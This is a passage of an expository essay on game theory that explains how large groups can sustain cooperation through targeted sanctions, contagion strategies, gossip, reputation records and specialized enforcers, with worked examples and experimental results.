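Without errors, the critical discount factor would be about 0.2 in all four groups. With errors, a group of a thousand may still be able to sustain cooperation, but members of a group of a hundred thousand would need to expect the game to last more than 10¹⁵ rounds.

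Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this pattern is general. Under collective punishment, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow almost exponentially with the number of players, however precisely the group observes what happened, because the group can use that information only to decide whether to punish everybody.

Now suppose that the record shows whose contribution is missing, and that the group can penalize that person in the next round. The group always penalizes a defector, and it mistakenly penalizes an honest contributor 1% of the time. At δ = 0.9, a penalty of 1.13 deters defection in a group of any size, and mistaken penalties reduce each contributor's payoff by only about 0.01 a round. Taylor's conditional cooperators know only how many people contributed, and they have no sanction that falls on one person.

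David Hume similarly thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow, since each would see that failing to do his part meant abandoning the project, but that a thousand people could not. Sugaya and Wolitzky treat their result as a formal version of Hume's intuition about collective threats, and observe that large groups that do cooperate tend to target offenders. Their example is a federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors its members' sales and can fine them or impound their syrup. But the government backs the federation, so it is poor evidence for cooperation without a state.

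Wolitzky describes a less formal case from rural Kenya, where Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty studied the minutes of school committee meetings. Committees in less ethnically diverse areas put more pressure on parents who owed school fees, for example by recommending a visit from the village chief, and their schools had more funding. This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest testing directly whether targeted sanctions outperform collective ones when information is scarce.

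### Seeing only one's neighbours

Members of a large group may observe a few people well and the rest not at all. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to them. Players observe these actions without error but can lie about what they saw.

Benso finds that a folk theorem holds for every payoff function that leaves enough room for rewards and punishments if and only if the network is 2-connected. A network is 2-connected if removing any one player leaves the others connected. A ring meets this condition, but a line and a star don't, and a player in the middle of either could suppress or falsify news passing between the others.

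After a deviation, the players spread the offender's name, punish the offender and then reward those who did their part. Random numbers attached to the messages help them detect false reports. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Michael Kahneman had earlier studied players who observe only their neighbours but make announcements to everyone, and Marie Laclau had proved a result for four players with local communication.

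The theorem guarantees cooperation only for δ close enough to 1, and the longer news of a defection takes to spread, the higher δ must be. On a ring of 100 players, the furthest player hears of a defection after 50 rounds if everyone passes it on honestly. If the others wait until then to respond together, the critical discount factor in the example with r = 5 rises from 0.192 to about 0.968. Benso's protocol against lying takes 97 blocks of 197 rounds on the same ring. Those 19,109 rounds would require a δ of about 0.9999. Benso designed the protocol to prove that cooperation is possible, so a faster one may exist.

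Private observation with errors creates another difficulty. Suppose players expect everyone to cooperate in the first round, and each receives a private signal with independent errors. A player who sees an apparent defection will attribute it to error and learn nothing from it about what the others saw. The player therefore expects the same behaviour from them as after a good signal, and will punish only if punishing and cooperating are equally attractive.

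Strategies can generally create this indifference only at a particular discount factor δ. A Blackwell equilibrium must hold at every sufficiently high δ, so Cavounidis and colleagues find that in such an equilibrium, players of the prisoner's dilemma with private signals of this kind defect in every round.

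## Community enforcement among people who change partners

In the models so far, the same people play together in every round. But trade, lending and casual favours often involve two people who may not deal with each other again for a long time. If one cheats the other, the victim has little chance to retaliate, so deterrence depends on how everyone else behaves.

### Two meanings of community

Taylor defines a community as a group whose members share beliefs and values, have direct and many-sided relations, and practise reciprocity. Some of this reciprocity is balanced, in which people return roughly what they received, and some is more generalized, in which they help without expecting a prompt return.

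Taylor calls conditional cooperation "a very precarious business", partly because it requires information about what others do. Members of a community can support it with their own sanctions, rewarding people with approval and punishing them with gossip, ridicule and shaming. He calls this a decentralized solution because many members take part in it, whereas his typical centralized solution is the state.

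One of his examples is a Swiss alpine village whose members have shared mountain pastures for more than five hundred years without ruining them. They keep outsiders off the land and regulate their own use of it. Villagers in Europe's open-field system did much the same, typically giving each user a quota and punishing those who exceeded it. These villages lay within larger states, so they are better evidence that groups can manage a resource themselves than that groups could do without a state.

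Taylor also notes that punishing a free rider takes effort, which each member would rather leave to the others. A group that relies on such sanctions must therefore already have solved another collective action problem. This is one reason he treats unaided conditional cooperation as the basic solution, on which the others depend.

Dealing with the same partners in several settings also does not automatically help cooperation. Wolitzky describes a 1990 result by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston on firms that compete in several markets. If the markets are identical, payoffs add up across them, and every firm sees what the others do, then the number of markets does not affect the critical discount factor. As in the game of separate dealings, the gain from cheating and the later loss both grow in proportion to that number.

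Linking different kinds of dealings can help, however. Suppose that two neighbours share tools and also look after each other's children. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round in each activity, but the gain from defecting is 0.25 with the tools and 1.25 with the children. Treated separately, the two activities require discount factors of at least 0.2 and 0.556. If a defection in either ends cooperation in both, a neighbour who defects in both gains 1.5 once and then loses 2 a round, so a discount factor of 0.429 is enough to sustain cooperation in both.

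In later game theory, community enforcement has the narrower meaning of third parties punishing someone who cheated another person. They need not share values with the victim or even know who the victim was. Wolitzky's examples include informal lending in two shantytown communities in Lima, which Karlan and colleagues studied in 2009. In their model, people who know both parties can vouch for a borrower, and a borrower who fails to repay loses his or her relationships with them. As the model predicted, direct and indirect connections mattered about equally for who borrowed from whom.

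### How one defection spreads

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that third parties can deter cheating even if people know nothing beyond their own experience. In his model, an even number of players form random pairs each round. They don't recognize one another, and they see only what happens in their own pair. As before, each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, a player gains G by defecting against a cooperator, and a lone cooperator gets −L.

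Everyone follows the contagion strategy, which is grim trigger adapted to changing partners:

1. Players cooperate in the first round.
2. They continue to cooperate as long as they have seen nothing but mutual cooperation in their own pairs.
3. Once they have defected or met a defector, they defect against every later partner.

A victim of cheating will probably punish somebody innocent, who then punishes others. Eventually the original cheater meets someone who has started defecting, and in the end everybody defects.

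A population of four is small enough to work out by hand. Let G = 1, so that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and do not discount the first round. Let v₁ be the total payoff of a player who starts defecting when nobody else is defecting, and v₂ the payoff of each defector when there are two.

In the first round the defector certainly meets a cooperator, gets 2 and turns the partner into a defector. Hence

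v₁ = 2 + δv₂

In the next round the two defectors meet each other with probability 1/3. They then get nothing, and there are still two defectors afterwards. With probability 2/3 they meet the two remaining cooperators instead. Each defector gets 2, and from then on all four players defect and earn nothing. So

v₂ = (2/3) × 2 + (1/3)δv₂

which gives v₂ = 4/(3 − δ) and v₁ = 2(3 + δ)/(3 − δ). Permanent cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ). It is at least as good as permanent defection if

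2δ² + 3δ − 3 ≥ 0

or δ ≥ 0.686. In a fixed pair the critical discount factor is 0.5. The higher requirement reflects the delay, since the defector can still exploit a cooperator in round 2 with probability 2/3.

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, extend this recursion to populations of any even size. They summarize the result in a contact rate, the number of cooperators a defector can expect to meet divided by the expected length of the game. If mutual defection is worth 0, a player gains nothing from permanent defection when the contact rate is at most 1/(1 + G). They also calculate how long it takes until everyone defects, which averages 2.5 rounds with four players.

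The collapse takes longer in a larger population, but less than proportionally. At first almost every defector meets a cooperator, so the number of defectors nearly doubles each round. Ten doublings reach about a thousand people, and twenty reach about a million. Wolitzky notes that contagion can therefore deter defection as long as 1 − δ is small compared with 1/log N.

The table compares contagion with personal retaliation, in which players recognize their partners and defect only against those who cheated them personally. It gives the requirements with G = 1, treating δ as the chance of another round. The contagion figures for the three largest populations are approximate:

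| Players, N | Critical discount factor, contagion | Expected rounds, contagion | Expected rounds, personal retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.686 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.806 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.894 | 9.4 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.948 | 19 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.965 | 29 | 1,000,000 |

Two particular people in a large population of N hardly ever meet again, so the game must last about N rounds for personal retaliation to sustain cooperation. With contagion, a hundredfold increase in the population adds only about ten rounds to the required length. For any fixed δ, however, contagion still fails to sustain cooperation in a large enough population.

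### Why a victim may prefer not to punish

These calculations show that contagion is a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough, but not that a victim would want to start defecting against innocent partners. In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) explains that someone who meets a defector in the first round knows that very few people have been affected, and can slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate.

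Take the four players again, but let G and L both be 0.2. Permanent defection doesn't pay if δ is at least 1/3. Now consider a player who was cheated in round 1 and thinks about cooperating once more before starting to defect:

1. With probability 2/3, the next partner is a cooperator. Defecting would gain 0.2 but turn this partner into a defector. Cooperating leaves one cooperator in the population, and the player has a 1/3 chance of meeting and exploiting that person in round 3. This is worth 0.4δ.
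2. With probability 1/3, the next partner is the original cheater, and cooperating costs 0.2.

A player gains by delaying the punishment if (2/3)(0.4δ) is greater than 0.2, or δ is above 3/4. Contagion is therefore credible only if δ is between 1/3 and 3/4.

Kandori addressed this by requiring a large L, so that a player would lose too much by cooperating with a possible defector. But in a large population, a player who has just seen a first defection is unlikely to meet another defector in the next round, so L has little effect on whether the player cooperates. Pei notes that if G is small, L must become implausibly large as the population grows.

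In 1994 Glenn Ellison found a more general solution. He made the punishment milder, to the point where a player who had seen only cooperation was just indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A player's reason to defect becomes stronger as more people defect, because one more defector then makes less difference to how cooperation develops. A player who has seen a defection therefore strictly prefers to defect.

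In one version, a public random event sometimes triggers an amnesty, after which everybody cooperates again. If the punishment continues with probability p after each round, the players' incentives depend on pδ instead of δ. In the example, players with a discount factor of 0.9 are too patient for ordinary contagion, but a 20% chance of amnesty after each round lowers pδ to 0.72, which is low enough.

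In the other version, which needs no random event, the players treat rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on as a second, and the remaining rounds as a third. A defection in one of these games has no effect on the other two. Successive plays of each game are three rounds apart, so its discount factor is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Camera and Gioffré (2018), in *Beyond Grim*, study a strategy of this kind, in which players who have seen a defection defect only in every Tth round. In the example with δ = 0.9, any T from 3 to 10 works. They also prove that for any discount factor, some T supports cooperation if G is small enough. They see this as a strategic reason for moderation, since patient people should not give up all future cooperation to punish a minor offence. It would also help explain why participants in experiments seldom use grim punishments and often use forgiving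 ones. But forgiveness has other possible explanations, and Wolitzky questions how realistic Ellison's constructions are.

### When cooperation is too cheap

Gioffré and Tampieri (2025), in *Community enforcement and the cost of cooperation*, hold patience fixed and vary the cost a player incurs to give the partner a benefit. People defect from the start if this cost is too high. If it is too low, they are unwilling to punish, because they lose little by cooperating with a few more partners to slow the collapse of cooperation.

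For four players with δ = 0.9, contagion is an equilibrium if the cost is between 20% and 81% of the benefit. In the earlier example, with G = L = 0.2, the cost is one sixth of the benefit, just below this range. Gioffré and Tampieri prove that for every discount factor and population size, there is some cost at which contagion is an equilibrium. When the cost is above a threshold that is less than half the benefit, punishing is always the best reply to a defection, however patient or numerous the players are. The cost is above this threshold when G = L = 1, so the punishments in the table of population sizes are also credible.

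They suggest that people who can choose the cost might raise it to make their threat credible. In the four-player example, raising it from one sixth to one fifth of the benefit would be enough. But this would lose part of the gain from cooperation every round, whereas Ellison's milder punishments reduce payoffs only if someone defects.

Contagion also depends on the fact that defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in the current round, which is a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, consider buyers who choose an expensive or a cheap product without knowing whether the seller has made an effort. An expensive product gives the buyer 2 if the seller made an effort and −1 if not. A cheap product gives 1 with effort and 0 without.

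Suppose one of ten sellers cheats a buyer in round 1. The buyer's next seller will probably be honest, so buying the expensive product is worth 1.7 on average and the cheap one only 0.9. Punishing would lower the buyer's payoff immediately and spread the bad behaviour. Deb and González-Díaz solve this problem with a long initial phase in which buyers don't react to cheating. By the time the punishments start, a cheated buyer expects that many others have been cheated too and will start punishing at the same time, which makes punishing worthwhile. Cooperation is then possible in many other games, but only if people can keep to a fairly elaborate timetable.

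### Larger groups with more witnesses

In *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) study strangers who meet in groups instead of pairs. They keep the population fixed and randomly divide it into groups of q players every round. Each player sees what happened in their own group and follows the contagion strategy.

In a group of q players, each player receives 1/(q − 1) for every other member who cooperates, plus α for defecting. Each player therefore gets 1 if everyone cooperates and α if everyone defects, whatever the size of the group. Duffy and Xie prove that contagion can sustain cooperation in any finite population if players are patient enough and both the benefit of mutual cooperation and the gain from defecting are large enough. The gain from defecting gives players a reason to carry out the punishment.

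For a population of 12, they calculate how large α can be before players start to defect, and how small it can be before players refuse to punish. At δ = 0.9 the limits are:

| Size of matched groups, q | Lowest α | Highest α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.705 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.822 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.851 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.900 |

The range widens at both ends as the groups grow. In a group of six, five people witness a defection, and they may have spread it to everyone by the next round. This makes defecting less attractive, and it also means that a player who has seen a defection can do little to slow the collapse by cooperating. When q = 12, the whole population meets in every round, as in Taylor's model.

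In the working-paper version, Duffy and Xie note that the effect of group size can be irregular when players are impatient. At δ = 0.3, the lowest α rises slightly from 0.039 in pairs to 0.040 in groups of three, then falls again in larger groups. A gain of exactly 0.04 meets both conditions in pairs but not in groups of three. This exception is tiny and concerns only the willingness to punish. At every discount factor they tried, larger groups made it easier to deter the first defection.

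Duffy and Xie change how many people see each defection but keep the population the same size, so their result is consistent with the earlier finding that larger fixed groups often cooperate less.

They tested the prediction with 93 participants in communities of 12, with a 75% chance of another round. In most sessions, each participant knowingly played with 11 computer players programmed to follow the contagion strategy. With α = 0.5, cooperation should be an equilibrium in groups of six but not in pairs, where the limit on α is about 0.40. Participants cooperated 80% of the time in groups of six and 36% in pairs. The rate in pairs was 69% when α was 0.3, which is below the limit. With α = 0.6, the rate was 80% in groups of six and 44% in groups of three, where the limit is 0.53.

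So people responded to the danger of starting a contagion when they knew what the others would do, but they cooperated much less when they didn't know. In groups of six with α = 0.5, replacing one computer player in the community with a second human reduced the human cooperation rate to 42%. With six humans and six computer players, the rate was 6% in one session and 10% in the other. The equilibrium conditions were the same in all these treatments, so they can't explain the fall. As in the experiments with fixed groups, the likely reason is strategic uncertainty, which is especially damaging here because one sceptical player can start a contagion that ends everyone's cooperation.

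### A few people who always defect

Even without strategic uncertainty, a population may contain people who always defect. Ellison's milder strategies can survive rare, independent mistakes because an amnesty lets cooperation resume. People who always defect do more damage than ordinary mistakes because they restart the contagion after every amnesty.

If each person in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of being such a defector, there is a 63% chance that at least one person is. Under ordinary contagion, one defector is enough to end all cooperation within about ten rounds.

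Wolitzky describes a theorem that he and Takuo Sugaya published in 2020, which covers every possible strategy in this setting. If players cannot recognize one another and each has a fixed chance of being a permanent defector, then in large enough populations the average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is close to that of universal defection. This is true at every discount factor. The reasoning takes three steps:

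1. An ordinary player who always defects looks exactly like one more permanent defector.
2. In a large population, there is almost the same chance of having any given number of permanent defectors as of having one more. The others' behaviour therefore cannot depend much on whether this player defects.
3. The player gains by defecting in each round and loses almost nothing later. An equilibrium can rule out this gain only if ordinary players almost always defect anyway.

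If people recognize their partners, patient players can rely on personal retaliation. But Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2021 that when some players always defect, no strategy based only on personal experience can sustain cooperation if the population is large compared with 1/(1 − δ). Each meeting tells a player about only one person, so finding out who can be trusted takes a number of rounds proportional to N. Seeing the latest actions of a fixed number of randomly chosen strangers doesn't help enough either. Contagion's great advantage over personal retaliation in the table of population sizes therefore depends on nobody being a permanent defector.

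Anonymity is therefore a more serious obstacle to cooperation without a state than impatience is. Members of a large society need to know whom to punish, because somebody will probably defect even if everyone fears that one defection will end all cooperation.

### Gossip and records

Gossip, one of Taylor's informal sanctions, can provide this knowledge. If partners can also exchange their opinions of everyone else before they play, each meeting conveys far more information than a single action does. Wolitzky reports that a folk theorem then holds again under fairly mild conditions, and that the required patience is again related to the logarithm of the population. News of an offender can spread as fast as defections do under contagion, without harming innocent people.

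In Kandori's second main result, each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes according to fixed rules. Suppose that anyone who defects against an unmarked partner receives a permanent mark, and that everyone defects against marked people without being marked for it. A cheater then gains G once and loses 1 in every later round, so with G = 1 the critical discount factor is 0.5 for a population of any size, as in a fixed pair. If 1% of people always defect and carry marks, the critical discount factor rises only to 0.503.

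This punishment is also credible, because defecting is the best choice in that round against someone who will defect anyway. Records can also make players willing to punish under contagion. Gioffré and Tampieri point out that if players can see what a new partner did in the previous round, someone who has been cheated can no longer slow the collapse by cooperating, because the new partner will see the earlier defection and defect regardless.

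On a trading site such as eBay, a person can escape a bad record by returning under a new name. To discourage this, newcomers must accept worse terms for a while. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that if people sometimes make mistakes, this limits how much any such system of records can achieve, however patient its users are.

People also need a reason to report honestly. When eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers often answered bad ratings with bad ratings, which discouraged complaints. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers. Traders punish offences by going elsewhere, so large-scale cooperation of this kind doesn't require a state to punish each one. But somebody has to keep the records and make the rules, which is more centralization than Taylor's communities need.

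### Specialized enforcers

A group can also appoint some of its members to punish offenders. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) compare this with community enforcement in a model where enforcers, like everyone else, do their job only if it benefits them.

Each producer chooses how much to contribute, and each contribution benefits everyone else, including the enforcer. The enforcer contributes nothing but can harm a producer who contributed too little, at a loss to itself. After one punishment, everyone returns to normal. If the enforcer fails to punish, the producers stop contributing for good.

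Suppose a group has 11 members, δ is 0.2, and a contribution of x is worth √x to every other member. If all 11 are producers and use grim trigger, they can sustain contributions of at most 4 each. A member who withholds a contribution of 4 saves 4 but loses 16 in every later round, a loss with a present value of 4.

If one member becomes an enforcer who can inflict one unit of harm for each unit spent, the ten remaining producers can sustain contributions of 6.25 each. A producer who contributes nothing saves 6.25 but loses the same amount in punishment. The enforcer spends 6.25 to punish, but failing to punish would forfeit benefits of 25 in every later round, which also have a present value of 6.25. The group's total payoff rises from 176 to 187.5 a round, even with one fewer producer.

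Withdrawing cooperation from offenders as well would make the enforcer less willing to punish them. The enforcer punishes only to preserve future cooperation, and would have less to protect if a producer's offence reduced that cooperation anyway. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when everyone sees all past actions and each unit the enforcer gives up to punish does at least one unit of harm, it is best to rely on a single punishment by the enforcer. With weaker means of punishment, the group should also withdraw some cooperation temporarily. If enforcement is very ineffective, everybody should remain a producer. In the example, this is certainly so if each unit given up does less than about 0.27 units of harm.

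Enforcers are most useful when groups are large and players are patient. They also make mistakes less dangerous. Under contagion, one mistaken defection can end cooperation, but with enforcers, a producer and an enforcer must both make a mistake for that to happen.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention Avner Greif's comparison of the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean with their Genoese rivals. The Maghribis relied on one another to punish dishonest agents, while the Genoese developed public institutions. Greif argued that the Genoese system proved more efficient as trade expanded.

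In the model, specialized punishment can do better than decentralized punishment, which supports part of the case for a state. But the model doesn't support the Hobbesian claim that people can't cooperate until someone forces them to. The enforcer punishes only because the producers would otherwise stop cooperating, so enforcement depends on conditional cooperation. Taylor made the same argument about the state, asking why self-interested people would pay the taxes that support its police.

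Enforcers in this model can harm people but cannot take their property. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that keeping enforcers from using force to enrich themselves is an important problem in practice. They regard this problem as similar to getting enforcers to punish properly, but this comparison assumes that producers can still withhold what the enforcers want.
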